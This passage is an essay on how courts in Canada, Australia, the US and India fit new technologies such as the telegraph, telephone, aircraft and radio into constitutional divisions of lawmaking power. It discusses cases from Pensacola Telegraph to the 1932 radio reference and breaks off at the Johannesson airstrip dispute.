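# How courts fit new technologies into old constitutional divisions of lawmaking power

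## How federal constitutions divide lawmaking power

In a federation, two levels of legislature make law for the same people: a national one for the whole country and a regional one for each state, province or, in Germany, *Land*. Justice Reddy (2011), in *GVK Inds. Ltd. & Anr Vs The Income Tax Officer & Anr*, an Indian Supreme Court judgment on tax, described the usual pattern: such countries divide lawmaking power by territory, and often by "matters or fields" as well. The drafters of the constitution list these fields. Canada's list dates from 1867 and Australia's from 1901, before television or computers existed. When a legislature passes a law about something the drafters did not know of, somebody, usually a court, has to decide which listed field the law falls under, and therefore whether that legislature had the power to pass it. Courts have done this for telephones, aircraft, radio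 and nuclear reactors, and legislatures now writing laws on artificial intelligence work under the same lists.

### The lists and the words that matter

When a constitution lists the subjects on which each level of government may make laws, each level can act without the other's permission. According to *The Distribution of Legislative Powers*, a guide from Canada's Library of Parliament (Brideau, Brosseau and Lowenger, 2022), Canada's national list includes subjects that affect the entire country, such as the armed forces and the currency, and some on which the drafters wanted one law everywhere, such as bankruptcy and divorce. The provinces got hospitals, prisons for short sentences and town government. Lawyers call each item in such a list a *head of power*. A head is exclusive if only one level may use it, and concurrent if both may.

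Most of the later disputes depend on the meaning of a few phrases. Section 91 of Canada's 1867 Act, as printed in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, first lets Parliament make laws for the "Peace, Order, and good Government of Canada" on anything the Act does not assign exclusively to the provinces. It then lists national subjects, including trade and commerce, the postal service and criminal law. Section 92 lists the provincial subjects. Item 13, "Property and Civil Rights in the Province", is much broader than it looks, covering contracts, consumer protection, labour law and the regulation of professions.

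Section 92(10) of the Constitution Act, 1867 gives the provinces power over "Local Works and Undertakings", with exceptions. The first, paragraph (a), covers "Lines of Steam or other Ships, Railways, Canals, Telegraphs, and other Works and Undertakings" that connect one province with another or extend beyond its borders. Section 91(29) gives Parliament whatever section 92 excepts, so a telegraph line from Ontario to Quebec is a national subject even though the word "Telegraphs" appears in the provincial list. Fraser, in *Some Comments on Subsection 92(10) of the Constitution Act, 1867*, traces this odd arrangement to a late reorganization of the draft. The 1864 draft had put interprovincial lines among the national powers and given telegraphic communication a separate entry. In the final Act, the telegraph became one example in a series ending in general words, which gave later lawyers far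 more to argue about than an entry for telegraphs alone would have.

Section 51(v) of Australia's Constitution, as published by the legal database AustLII, lets the national Parliament legislate on "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, and other like services". India's Constitution, which took effect in 1950, has three lists of subjects in its *Seventh Schedule*, published by the Ministry of External Affairs. List I is for the national Parliament, List II is for the states and List III is for both. Entry 31 of List I reads "Posts and telegraphs; telephones, wireless, broadcasting and other like forms of communication". The states hold "Public order" (List II, Entry 1) and "Betting and gambling" (Entry 34), and these short entries have since had to cover an online gaming industry. The US list is the oldest and least detailed. Article I, section 8 lets Congress "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations,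 and among the several States", and "establish Post Offices and post Roads".

No list of powers is complete, so each system also needs a rule for which level of government can make laws on unlisted subjects (the *residuary power*) and a rule for conflicts between the two levels' laws.

| Federation | Who legislates on unlisted subjects | Whose law prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Largely the national Parliament (opening words of section 91) | National law, except on old age pensions |
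| Australia | The states (section 107) | National law (section 109) |
| India | The national Parliament (List I, Entry 97; Article 248) | National law, though on a concurrent subject a state law with the President's assent can prevail in that state until Parliament overrides it (Article 254) |
| United States | The states (Tenth Amendment) | National law (Article VI) |
| Germany | The *Länder* (Basic Law, Articles 30 and 70) | National law (Article 31), apart from a few subjects on which a *Land* may deviate |
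| European Union, for comparison | The member states (Treaty on European Union, Article 5) | EU law, under the Court of Justice's case law |

Canada's row is qualified with "largely" because provincial powers over property and civil rights, and over local and private matters, cover much of what is new before the residuary power applies. Parliament has relied on that power mainly to fill gaps in the lists, to meet emergencies, and to deal with matters of *national concern*, meaning distinct matters that the provinces cannot handle separately. Brideau and colleagues add that the Canadian division is exhaustive, so every new subject, even one that nobody could have imagined in 1867, must fit under some existing power.

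A national government's argument for its power to legislate depends on who holds power over subjects the constitution does not list. In India, the national government does, so its lawyers can win by showing that a new subject appears in neither the states' list nor the concurrent list. In Australia and the United States, unlisted subjects go to the states, so the national government's lawyers must show that the wording of an existing national power is broad enough to cover the new subject.

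### Courts classify laws

Courts classify individual laws, or should, rather than assigning a whole technology to one level of government. Many laws can apply to the same technology. In Canada, for example, Parliament can ordinarily regulate telephone lines between provinces and prohibit fraud by phone, while the provinces can ordinarily regulate contracts between phone companies and their customers.

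Canada's constitution does not assign the environment to either level of government, and both legislate on it. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on a national statute for assessing the effects of large projects such as mines. Chief Justice Richard Wagner accepted that Parliament could legislate to protect the environment and asked whether it could pass this particular scheme. The Court upheld the part covering projects that national authorities carry out or finance, on federal land or abroad. It found the rest, which covered a much wider set of "designated projects", unconstitutional because effects on nationally controlled subjects did not drive officials' decisions under it, and because the Act defined those effects too broadly. The vote was five to two (Supreme Court of Canada, *Case in Brief*, 2023).

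Judges decide such cases in three steps. They first identify the law's main purpose and effect, which Canadian and Indian courts call its *pith and substance*. They then interpret the heads of power and place the law under one or more of them. If both levels of government have valid laws on the same activity, the judges resolve any conflict between those laws.

Step one, describing the law, has a poor reputation among scholars. The description often seems to settle how the law is classified, and critics suspect that judges choose it while claiming to discover it. Ian Lee, in *"Pith and Substance" Re-examined* (2025), concedes that a statute has no hidden essence for a judge to find. He compares the step with fact-finding in any other case. To decide whether somebody committed theft, a court needs to know who owned the object but not what colour it was, because the definition of theft refers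 to ownership. Similarly, the heads of power determine which features of a law count, so two judges who describe a statute differently may really disagree about the constitution. That seems right, and it means that courts often decide at the second step what their judgments attribute to the first.

Australia's High Court gave up the "pith and substance" test in the middle of the twentieth century. It now asks whether a law has a sufficient connection with a listed subject, even if the law also concerns an unlisted one. Indian courts kept the older test, partly because it allows a law to affect a subject assigned to another legislature and still be valid. The Privy Council, a panel of judges in London, was then the highest court for much of the British Empire. In a 1947 appeal from Bengal, it upheld a provincial law that affected promissory notes, a national subject, because the law was in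 substance about moneylending.

Legislatures also have an *incidental power* to make laws that support their use of each head of power. A parliament with power over lighthouses can fine people who damage the lamps, though its list of powers doesn't mention vandalism. The US Constitution expressly lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers, and section 51(xxxix) of the Australian Constitution is similar. Canadian judges developed the rule themselves, and under their version, the more a provision intrudes on the other level of government's subjects, the more closely it must fit the rest of its Act.

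### When two valid laws meet

Lawmaking powers normally overlap. ABlawg (2023), the University of Calgary's law blog, explains that Canada's *double aspect* doctrine lets both levels of government regulate the same facts from different perspectives, each using its own heads of power. In the standard example, Parliament punishes drunk driving as a crime, a province suspends the driver's licence to keep the roads safe, and both laws stand.

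If a national law and a provincial law conflict, the national law prevails. Canadian lawyers call this *paramountcy*. The provincial law stays on the books but has no effect to the extent of the conflict. Canadian courts find a conflict only when nobody can obey both laws or when the provincial law defeats the purpose of the national one. A stricter provincial rule usually survives. For example, national law let shops display tobacco, but Saskatchewan banned displays wherever children could enter. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2005 that a shopkeeper could comply with both laws by hiding the cigarettes or keeping children out.

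Under the American doctrine of *preemption*, Congress can displace state law expressly, or by regulating a field so thoroughly that courts infer it left no room for the states. Australian courts follow a similar rule about covering the field. A national statute can therefore displace regional laws in the United States or Australia where a similar one in Canada would usually leave them in force.

Canada has a second, blunter doctrine called *interjurisdictional immunity*. It prevents one level of government's laws from impairing the core of the other's exclusive powers, even when the laws do not conflict. In *Opsis* (2025), the Supreme Court of Canada used it to hold that Quebec's licensing law for private security did not apply to an airport security company. Mondaq's *When Federal and Provincial Law Collide* presents the ruling as reaffirming the existing framework, in which judges should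 usually consider immunity before paramountcy. York University's *Cooperative Federalism in Peril?* (2025) calls the ruling a notable shift. On either reading, a valid provincial law may not apply to businesses under federal control.

### General words after specific ones

New technologies cause the most difficulty at the second step, when judges interpret the heads of power. Much of the argument concerns catch-all phrases that follow a short list, such as Australia's "other like services". Under an old legal rule called *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind", the general words cover only things of the same kind as the specific ones before them.

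In Canada's paragraph (a), "other Works and Undertakings" means transport and communication because it follows ships, railways, canals and telegraphs. Read alone, the phrase could cover any business that crosses a provincial border, such as a chain of bakeries. Fraser treats the narrower reading as settled. He also distinguishes two words that judges have often blurred. A *work* is a physical thing, such as a cable, while an *undertaking* is an organised service that uses physical things. Somebody who sends signals without any cable may therefore have no work that crosses the border and still run an undertaking that does.

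Under the rule, a judge must still decide which shared feature defines the kind. Post, telegraph and telephone all carry messages over a distance. In 1901 they were also government departments, open to anyone who paid, and people used them mostly for private exchanges. If the defining feature is carrying messages over a distance, almost any later medium qualifies, but if it is private exchange, broadcasting does not. Judges often choose between reading by function, meaning what a service does for people, and reading by means, meaning how it works technically. Chief Justice John Latham chose function in the High Court of Australia's *The King against Brislan; Ex parte Williams* (1935), a case about an unlicensed radio set. The Parliamentary Education Office's *If the Constitution was written in 1901*, a page for the public, still cites section 51(v) to answer a question about the internet.

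### Fixed meaning and the living tree

These techniques reflect a disagreement about whether old words keep their old meaning. The most famous text in that disagreement is the Privy Council's *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929), which lawyers cite as *Edwards v Canada* (1930). It reversed Canada's Supreme Court and held that the "qualified Persons" whom the Governor General could appoint to the Senate included women. Lord Sankey wrote that the 1867 Act had planted "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits", and that judges should give it a large and liberal reading.

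Readers disagree about how much Sankey meant by the living tree metaphor. Sharpe, in *The Persons Case and the Living Tree Theory of Constitutional Interpretation*, reads the judgment as a progressive theory of interpretation that broke with a long line of cases. Most of the judgment, however, is close reading of the text. For instance, the drafters had written "male" in sections 41 and 84 when they meant men, so "persons" in section 24 presumably meant more than men. *Much Ado About a Living Tree*, a 2012 post on the Canadian law blog Double Aspect, calls the reasoning mostly plain, careful statutory interpretation. Sankey also said that the case did not concern the division of powers under sections 91 and 92, a caveat that people who quote the metaphor tend to omit.

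Honickman (2019), in *The Original Living Tree*, argues that the words in the lists have a fixed meaning. The lists record a bargain between governments, and a judge who changes what the words mean changes the bargain without asking the parties. He can cite Sankey himself, who warned in a later case about aircraft against whittling down "the original contract upon which the federation was founded". This view can accommodate inventions because a word can apply to new things without changing its meaning, as "vehicle" did when the motor car arrived. E. M. Mitchell, the government's barrister in *Brislan*, made the same argument, saying that the Constitution's meaning could not fluctuate and that its drafters had chosen wide words to cover future inventions.

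The best reply to Honickman's defense of close reading is that the text often doesn't settle the question, as Honickman's own history shows. William O'Connor in 1939 and Gerald Browne in 1967 both applied the ordinary rules of statutory reading to Canada's Act, but O'Connor concluded that it created a strong national Parliament, while Browne concluded that it created strong provinces. The scholar William Lederman concluded that judges should look to the ongoing life of the country instead. Honickman fairly answers that close reading was only ever supposed to narrow the range of plausible answers, but somebody still has to choose among them. There is a good deal to choose when a constitution covers vast subjects in a few words and many governments must agree to amend it.

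The disagreement may not matter much for a plain invention, since a judge of either school can call radio a kind of telegraph. It matters more when an activity stays the same but its consequences spread. Burning coal in a power station was an old practice in 2021, when the Supreme Court of Canada upheld national standards for pricing greenhouse gas emissions. The majority treated the standards as a matter of national concern because one province's failure to act would harm people in the others, a fact the judges could not have found in any fixed list of words.

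## The telegraph and the telephone, 1877 to 1905

The telegraph and the telephone were the first electrical inventions that judges had to fit under older legal terms. Lawyers kept citing three rulings from this period: one American, one English and one in a Canadian appeal that the Privy Council heard in London. When *Brislan*, the radio case, reached the High Court of Australia in 1935, both the government's barrister and Chief Justice Latham cited all three.

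### Florida's telegraph monopoly

In December 1866 Florida's legislature gave a local business, the Pensacola Telegraph Company, the "sole and exclusive" right to run telegraph lines in the state's two westernmost counties. The company had $5,000 of capital. Its line replaced one lost in the Civil War and followed a railway from the port of Pensacola to the Alabama border. States often made such grants because investors hesitated to fund a bridge or canal if a competitor could ruin the business once it became profitable.

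Five months earlier, by contrast, Congress had passed an Act that let any telegraph company organised under a state's law build lines over federal public land, across navigable waters and along "military or post roads", provided the company accepted certain terms in writing. Under those terms, the government's telegrams had priority, at rates the Postmaster General set, and after five years the United States could buy the company out. Federal law also classed every railroad as a post road.

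Western Union, a New York corporation, accepted these terms in 1867. In February 1874 the Florida legislature authorised a railroad to build a telegraph line along its track and to sell the rights, although the Pensacola company, which held a grant from the state, already had wires there. Later that year the railroad gave Western Union permission to put up a line there, and the Pensacola company sued.

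In March 1878, the US Supreme Court ruled six to two for Western Union in *Pensacola Telegraph Company v. Western Union Telegraph Company*, a case from its October 1877 term. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Congress's powers over interstate commerce and over post offices and post roads, neither of which mentions the telegraph. He wrote that these powers covered more than the tools in use when the states adopted the Constitution, and that they "keep pace with the progress of the country". They had already extended from the horse and rider to the stage-coach, from the sailing vessel to the steamboat, and then to the railroad.

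Waite's reason is easier to defend than his slogan, because even a judge who holds constitutional words to a fixed meaning could accept it. He said the drafters had given Congress power over a business, and that the power lasted as long as the business did, whatever equipment people used. He cited figures showing that more than eighty per cent of telegrams concerned commerce. Merchants used them to buy goods, make contracts and direct ships.

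The facts also supported Waite's decision. The two Florida counties covered by the grant ran from Alabama to the Gulf of Mexico, and the federal government had a navy yard, forts and custom-houses there. If the grant stood, a merchant in New York or an official in Washington could telegraph Pensacola only through one local company. Waite held that the 1866 Act in effect prohibited state monopolies of this kind, so Florida's grant could not keep Western Union out.

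Chief Justice Waite's holding in *Pensacola Telegraph Co. v. Western Union* was narrower than his famous statement that Congress's powers over commerce and the postal service "keep pace with the progress of the country." He decided that Congress could stop a state from obstructing the telegraph, but left open whether Congress could take the telegraph into the postal service and exclude everybody else. He also left open how far Florida could have gone if Congress had passed no law. Western Union still needed the owner's consent to build on private land.

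Justice Stephen Field dissented, though he fully agreed about the telegraph's importance to trade. He thought Congress had meant only post roads on federal land, since the Act also let companies take stone and timber from "such public lands". Justice Ward Hunt dissented on that ground alone. Field also objected that the ruling let a New York corporation do local business in Florida, carrying messages between Florida towns, without the state's permission and at rates the state could not control. He argued that the Constitution gave Congress power over commerce "among" the states, and that most of any state's commerce never left it. If Congress could do this for telegraphs, he reasoned, it could do the same for railways. City streets could be post roads too, and Field thought it would be strange if an outside company could put up poles along them against a city's wishes.

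Waite's opinion explains why Congress can protect messages that cross a state line, but it gives no test for how much purely local traffic Congress can protect along with them. The same difficulty came up again in Canada, over the use of Toronto's streets.

### The telephone under Britain's telegraph Acts

Britain's Telegraph Act 1869 gave the Postmaster General a monopoly on sending telegrams. The telephone arrived a few years later, and when the Edison company began to offer telephone service in London, the government sued to enforce the monopoly. According to a summary of *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London* (1880), the law defined a telegram as a message sent by telegraph, and a telegraph as including any apparatus for sending messages "by means of electric signals". In 1869 the only such apparatus worked by breaking and restoring a current, which produced the clicks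 of Morse code. The telephone carried a human voice by a new process. The company argued that an Act could not apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed it.

The Edison Telephone Company's witness William Thomson, the physicist who later became Lord Kelvin, had written a very general definition of "telegraph" for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. In *Legal Testimony* (1880), Thomson swore that he had never meant it to include Bell's or Edison's instrument, and that neither was correctly called a telegraph. Another scientist, Stokes, gave similar evidence. The printed transcript of the proceedings, listed in the archive of the Institution of Engineering and Technology as *The Attorney General v The Edison Telephone Company of London Ltd*, fills 303 pages.

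Baron Pollock and Mr Justice Stephen still ruled for the Post Office. As Latham later summarised their reasoning, Parliament had deliberately chosen words "embracing future discoveries" in the use of electricity to convey messages. The judges said the definition would cover electric signals sent "through the earth or the air", if that were possible, and even household bells on hand-pulled wires, if somebody arranged them as a code. They held that a telephone conversation was a message, or at least a communication sent by telegraph, and was therefore a telegram in law.

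Thomson's evidence about how physicists used the word "telegraph" failed because Parliament had defined the word by what the apparatus did. The ruling went further than *Pensacola* in one respect, because Pollock and Stephen placed a new device under a word that already named a particular device, whereas Waite had placed one under a general power over commerce.

But the judges were interpreting a statute, and that limits the ruling's use. Britain had no list of subjects dividing lawmaking between two levels of government, and nobody doubted that Parliament could legislate on telephones. The judges had to decide only whether the company was infringing a monopoly that an existing Act had created. If they had read the Act too widely, Parliament could have corrected them the following year. But when a court reads a word in a federal constitution too widely, it moves power from one legislature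 to another, and only a constitutional amendment or a later court can move it back. The 1869 Act also defined "telegraph", and the definition largely settled the question, while Canada's 1867 Act lists "Telegraphs" without defining the word.

Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that an MP asked in 1898 whether any court had ever treated a telephone as a telegraph for a purpose other than the Post Office monopoly. The minister could cite only the Edison case, which was about that monopoly. Barristers in later constitutional cases still cited it as a good example of judges reading an old word to cover a new machine. It is a good example, but it gives a constitutional court no reason to read a constitution's undefined words as broadly.

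### A national telephone company on city streets

The Canadian Parliament incorporated the Bell Telephone Company of Canada in 1880 and gave it power to run lines along public streets and beyond a single province. Parliament's authority to do this was at first in doubt. *Responsible government in the Dominions*, an early study of the self-governing parts of the British Empire, records that in 1881 the Quebec courts denied Bell any right to operate in that province under the national Act, and that local Acts followed. Ontario's Act, passed in 1882, made Bell's use of city streets depend on agreement with the local council. Some twenty years later, Bell and the city of Toronto were in court over whether the company could dig trenches and put up poles in the streets without the city's consent.

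The city had a respectable argument. Streets are local, and the provinces control both town government and "Local Works and Undertakings". A pole on a Toronto corner does not connect Ontario with anywhere else, and most of the calls on its wires went to other people in Toronto.

The Privy Council nevertheless held in *Toronto v Bell Telephone* (1905) that Bell did not need the city's consent, because Ontario could not give a city a veto over a service under Parliament's authority. Section 92(10)(a) excepts telegraphs and other undertakings that connect provinces from provincial control, and Lord Macnaghten saw no difference between a telegraph company with power to extend beyond one province and a telephone company with the same power. The city argued that Bell ran two businesses, a long-distance one under Parliament and a local one under Ontario, but Lord Macnaghten refused to split them.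 Fraser concludes from this case and a later one about buses that when one operator carries on a single activity, such as sending telephone signals, its local and long-distance parts are not "separate and distinct businesses".

The Privy Council reached the result that Field had found strange, but by a different route. In the Florida case, Congress had displaced a state law that got in the way of telegraphs, and the justices did not need to say who controlled the telegraph business as a whole. In the Toronto case, the judges classified the whole service and assigned it to the national legislature. This had a much bigger consequence, because Canada's national power over such undertakings is exclusive. The city lost even though its complaint concerned poles and trenches, because the court classified the organised service that used them.

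The judges looked at what Parliament had authorised Bell to do, not at where its wires ran at the time of the lawsuit. Fraser cites the case for the point that an undertaking can exist in law before anybody has carried it out. This approach is practical because a telephone network begins as separate local exchanges that are joined later. If jurisdiction followed the wires, Bell would have been a provincial company until its first line crossed a border and a national one after that, and any city on the route could have blocked the line before it got there.

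The Privy Council had already decided a railway case in much this way. Parliament had authorised a Montreal company to extend its line into Ontario. The company never built the extension, and in 1875 it tried to hand itself over to the Quebec government. In *Bourgoin* (1880) the judges held that Quebec's legislature could not approve the transfer. Fraser concludes that authorising the extension was enough to make the company a national subject. Canada's Supreme Court later took a similar view of electric power. *Responsible government in the Dominions* reports that the court's judges agreed that an Act providing for a company to connect its wires with those of foreign countries put the company under national jurisdiction.

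This rule might let Parliament give itself power simply by naming two provinces in a company's charter. The cases do not fully remove this concern. In the 1954 bus case, however, the Privy Council said that an undertaking may exist once its promoter has made "all the essential arrangements", which suggests that a charter's wording alone might not be enough.

Treating the service as the unit also raises the question of where a service ends. Montreal's street railway connected with a line under national control, and each company ran cars over the other's tracks, but in 1912 the Privy Council left the street railway with the province because neither line left the island. Fraser draws the line according to whether the national undertaking depends on the other operation, not the reverse. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Canada held that installing switching equipment was part of a national telephone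 undertaking because the network could not keep running without it. In an earlier case, the Federal Court of Appeal held that an Ontario freight forwarder was not a national undertaking, even though it relied entirely on the national railway to carry its shipments to other provinces.

Latham took *Toronto v Bell* to mean that "telegraphs" in the Canadian list includes telephones. On that reading, the case resembles the Edison case. But the list's closing words, "other Works and Undertakings", would also have covered Bell, and the Privy Council relied on both terms in its 1932 broadcasting decision.

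### What Australia's drafters took from America

Australia's drafters finished their list before *Toronto v Bell*, so they could have learned only from the American and English cases. Section 51(v) of the Australian Constitution names the telegraph and the telephone, whereas it took a lawsuit, *Pensacola*, to establish that the US Congress could protect telegraph lines. Latham wrote that the drafters "doubtless" hoped to avoid the uncertainty that had led to that case. He slightly misdescribed it as concerning "telephonic messages", although the dispute was over telegraph lines.

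His explanation is plausible, but he inferred it and quoted nothing from the drafters' debates to support it. The drafters hardly needed the American experience to think of the telephone, since the colonies already ran telephone departments, which section 69 transferred to the new national government. The American experience would better explain the catch-all "other like services", which allows for later inventions. Mitchell, the government's barrister in *Brislan*, also suggested a financial motive, that the national government earned money from the post, telegraph and telephone and wanted to protect that revenue from later inventions.

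Whatever their motive, the drafters settled in advance the questions that *Pensacola* and the Edison case raised about the telegraph and the telephone. Australian lawyers would still have to argue about whether any later invention was a "like" service, as they did when radio arrived.

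## Aircraft and radio in Canada

Canada's 1867 list of lawmaking powers named ships, railways and telegraphs but not aircraft, and radio had not yet been invented. Between October 1931 and February 1932 the Privy Council put both aircraft and radio under the national Parliament. The judges gave several reasons each time, and in 1937 the Privy Council rejected one of the main ones. Canadian courts have since had to decide which of the other reasons can support a ruling about an airfield, a cable television company or a mobile phone mast.

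### The Paris treaty on flying

In 1919 the peace conference in Paris drew up a convention on air navigation, which the King later ratified for the whole British Empire. Also in 1919, Canada's Parliament passed the Air Board Act, which gave a national board supervision of "all matters connected with aeronautics", including air routes and the licensing of every aerodrome. The provinces objected because a plane can take off and land within a single province, and because an aerodrome is land, which fell under provincial power over property.

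The national government took the matter to the Supreme Court of Canada by a *reference*, a procedure that lets it ask the Court legal questions without waiting for a lawsuit. In 1930 the Court held that the provinces had the primary authority over flying, and that Parliament had only the power it needed to carry out the treaty and to legislate on its own listed subjects.

On 22 October 1931 the Privy Council disagreed. Lord Sankey, who had written the "living tree" passage two years before, relied mainly on section 132 of the 1867 Act, which gives Parliament the powers it needs to perform Canada's obligations, "as part of the British Empire", under treaties between the Empire and foreign countries. The Paris convention was such a treaty, and it covered almost everything about flying. Sankey added that three listed national subjects (trade, the mail and defence) covered more of the field.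 If anything remained, no specific words gave it to the provinces, so it fell to Parliament under the residuary power. He refused to treat flying as a matter of property and civil rights or, as the national government had suggested, as a kind of "Navigation and Shipping".

At the end of the Privy Council's judgment in *In re The Regulation and Control of Aeronautics in Canada* (1931), Lord Sankey said that the judges were also influenced by the importance of flying, which had "attained such dimensions as to affect the body politic of the Dominion". The headnote lists "National Interest and Importance" among the points in the case, although Sankey's decision hardly depended on it. Importance is an awkward reason for giving a legislature power. In 1896 Lord Watson had warned that if Parliament could legislate on provincial subjects whenever they also concerned the whole country, it could legislate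 on almost any provincial subject.

### Quebec's case on radio

Radio reached the Supreme Court while the aircraft case was under appeal to London. In 1929 a royal commission under the banker John Aird had recommended a national, publicly owned broadcasting system. Quebec disputed Parliament's power over radio and referred the question, along with its own regulatory scheme, to its appeal court. In February 1931 the national government responded with its own reference to the Supreme Court. *Documents of Canadian Broadcasting* (Bird, 1988) reprints the judgments that followed. Chief Justice Francis Anglin wanted to wait for the ruling on aircraft, but his colleagues thought the government needed an answer before the next session of Parliament.

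Canada had 67 licensed broadcasting stations and used 17 of the 96 channels in the broadcasting band, sharing 11 of those 17 with the United States. The main difficulty was interference. According to a textbook that Justice Smith consulted, a fifty-watt transmitter, with the power of a house lamp, gave good reception for ten miles but could disturb other stations' signals six hundred miles away.

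Quebec's lawyers, Charles Lanctôt and Aimé Geoffrion, argued that transmitters and receivers are property located in a province, and that anyone who operates one exercises a civil right there. Alternatively, they argued, radio was a "merely local or private" matter under section 92(16). They conceded that Parliament could regulate ships' radio, as part of navigation, and could carry out treaties. They claimed everything else for the provinces, which could settle interference by agreement among themselves. Lanctôt added that directional "beam" transmitters could already keep most of the waves from spreading to the sides and rear. Neither judgment records an argument based on the provinces' power over education, though Smith counted education among radio's uses.

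On 30 June 1931 the Court ruled for Parliament by three votes to two, but the majority disagreed on why. Anglin admitted that he was moved largely by "overwhelming convenience", which he thought amounted to necessity, and he classed radio under the word "telegraphs". Justices Newcombe and Smith preferred the residuary power, reasoning that radio is on neither list because its waves cross provincial borders and it is therefore not a local matter. Anglin and Newcombe both limited their answers to the science of the day. Anglin wrote that radio might become a local matter if engineers ever learned to confine the waves within a province, which could take it out of Parliament's control.

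Justice Thibaudeau Rinfret's dissent is the best statement of the provinces' case. He wrote that a right does not stop being provincial because its exercise has effects elsewhere. Ontario law governs the owners of a Toronto newspaper even though people read it all over Canada, and a brass band playing beside a provincial border does not become a national subject when people on the other side hear it. He read the exception for interprovincial lines in section 92(10)(a) as a list of connected physical things under one operator, whereas radio has no wire and a station does not know who its listeners are. The provinces could deal with interference between Canadian stations by agreement, but only a treaty could deal with interference from stations in the United States, since no Canadian law could silence them. He accepted that central control might be more practical, but said that practicality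 was not a rule for interpreting a constitution.

Rinfret's examples leave out interference, though. Unlike a radio station, a newspaper cannot disrupt another one six hundred miles away. But his point about convenience was fair, and Anglin had more or less conceded it.

The other dissenter, Justice Lamont, would have treated transmission and reception separately. He accepted that Parliament must have wide control over transmission, because waves cross borders and nations have to agree on frequencies. But a receiver captures the wave and turns it into sound on somebody's land in one province, so he would have called it a "local work".

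### Four grounds for national control

Viscount Dunedin, who had sat with Sankey in the aircraft case, delivered the Privy Council's judgment on 9 February 1932. He upheld Parliament's power on four grounds, whose later influence has varied widely.

The treaty argument rested on the Washington radio convention of 1927. Canada had signed this treaty for itself, so it was not an Empire treaty and section 132 did not apply. Dunedin conceded this but said that "it comes to the same thing", because other countries would hold Canada as a whole responsible if somebody there broke the convention, and only Parliament could bind everybody in Canada with one law.

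Dunedin reasoned that nobody in 1867 had expected Canada to make treaties of its own. Neither list of powers mentions carrying out such treaties, so the job fell to Parliament under the residuary power in the opening words of section 91. Newcombe and Smith had relied on the same words, but they had argued that radio itself was on neither list. Because Dunedin's argument was about performing Canadian treaties, his residuary ground could be no stronger than his treaty ground.

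The provinces answered that the convention did not settle who controlled broadcasting between one province and another. Dunedin then turned to section 92(10)(a), the exception that had decided *Toronto v Bell Telephone*, and held that broadcasting fell under both the word "telegraphs" and the general words about undertakings. He agreed that in everyday speech a telegraph has a wire. But the Oxford Dictionary gave the word's original meaning as an apparatus for sending messages to a distance, usually by signs, and the Privy Council had already departed from the strict meaning by including the telephone. Dunedin was plainly reading the word by function. The dictionary is slightly strange evidence for that reading, because the original sense came from visual signalling before the electric telegraph, while the drafters of 1867 were presumably thinking of wires and poles.

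Rinfret's objection that no wire linked the provinces was stronger when applied to the word "undertakings". Dunedin answered that an undertaking "is not a physical thing but is an arrangement" that uses physical things. A service could therefore connect two provinces even if nothing solid ran between them.

Dunedin still had to answer Lamont's division between transmitters and receivers, which had become the provinces' main argument. The provinces said that a badly used transmitter might break the convention, but a receiver normally disturbs only its close neighbours. Dunedin held that once Parliament controlled the transmitter, the receiver "must share its fate", because broadcasting is a system that cannot exist without both. He drew on *Toronto v Bell* for the futility of splitting one undertaking into two, and closed by remarking that divided control would produce confusion and inefficiency.

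This argument shows that receivers depend on transmitters, but not that the two form one undertaking. A lamp is useless without a power station, but a government that regulates the station does not necessarily regulate the lamp. Bell had owned both its local and its long-distance lines, whereas a farmer who bought a radio set had made no arrangement with anyone at the station. Practical considerations probably decided the question. The national government licensed receivers, collected $449,010 in fees in 1929–30 and prosecuted 1,267 people that year for listening without a licence. Supporters of a national broadcaster counted on those fees to pay for it.

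Within months, Prime Minister R. B. Bennett introduced a bill to create such a broadcaster. He told the House of Commons that the air was a natural resource over which the recent ruling had given Parliament complete jurisdiction. Dunedin had written nothing about natural resources, which in Canada mostly belong to the provinces.

### What the Labour Conventions case left standing

Bennett's government then relied on the treaty argument to regulate labour, a much larger subject. It ratified international labour conventions and passed national laws on minimum wages, working hours and a weekly day of rest, which would ordinarily be provincial matters. In 1936 the Supreme Court of Canada split evenly on the laws. Chief Justice Lyman Duff and Justices Davis and Kerwin would have upheld them because they read the aircraft and radio cases as giving Parliament exclusive power to carry out international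 agreements.

The Privy Council rejected that reading in 1937, in the *Labour Conventions* case. Lord Atkin, who had also heard the aircraft case, held that a treaty Canada makes for itself does not expand Parliament's powers. If the treaty's subject is provincial, only the provinces can pass the laws to carry it out. Otherwise the national government could gain power over any provincial subject by signing a treaty about it.

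Atkin also had to explain the precedents. The aircraft case concerned an Empire treaty, so section 132 "clearly applied", and he dismissed Sankey's closing remark about importance as *obiter*, a passing comment that is not binding. The radio convention, he said, had dealt with matters that belonged to Parliament anyway. That is a generous account of what Dunedin wrote. It removed the treaty ground for radio, along with Dunedin's version of the residuary ground. The grounds based on the word "telegraphs" and the interprovincial undertaking were unaffected, because neither depended on treaties.

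Since then, federal authority over broadcasting has rested mainly on the concept of an undertaking. In May 2022, a speaker before a parliamentary committee still called the 1932 ruling the principal case for all national regulation of broadcasting, and explained that it depends on an undertaking whose facilities reach beyond the province (openparliament.ca, 2022).

### An airstrip on the Red River

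After 1937, federal control of aviation had a weaker legal basis than federal control of radio because it rested chiefly on one treaty, the Paris convention. Canada withdrew from that convention effective April 1947 and replaced it with the Chicago convention, which it had signed in its own name. Section 132 therefore no longer supported the national Aeronautics Act.

Konrad Johannesson, a charter pilot, brought the problem to court. He flew small planes out of Winnipeg to the north, on floats in summer and skis in winter. To have a floatplane repaired, he had to take it apart at a private dock and truck it through the city to the main airport. After a long search he found the one suitable site, with level land beside a straight stretch of the Red River, in the rural municipality of West St Paul. In May 1948 the municipality banned aerodromes there under a Manitoba statute, first passed in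 1920, that let municipalities license or prohibit them. The Manitoba courts upheld the ban without having been told that the Paris convention had lapsed. Counsel for the national government explained this only when the case reached Ottawa.

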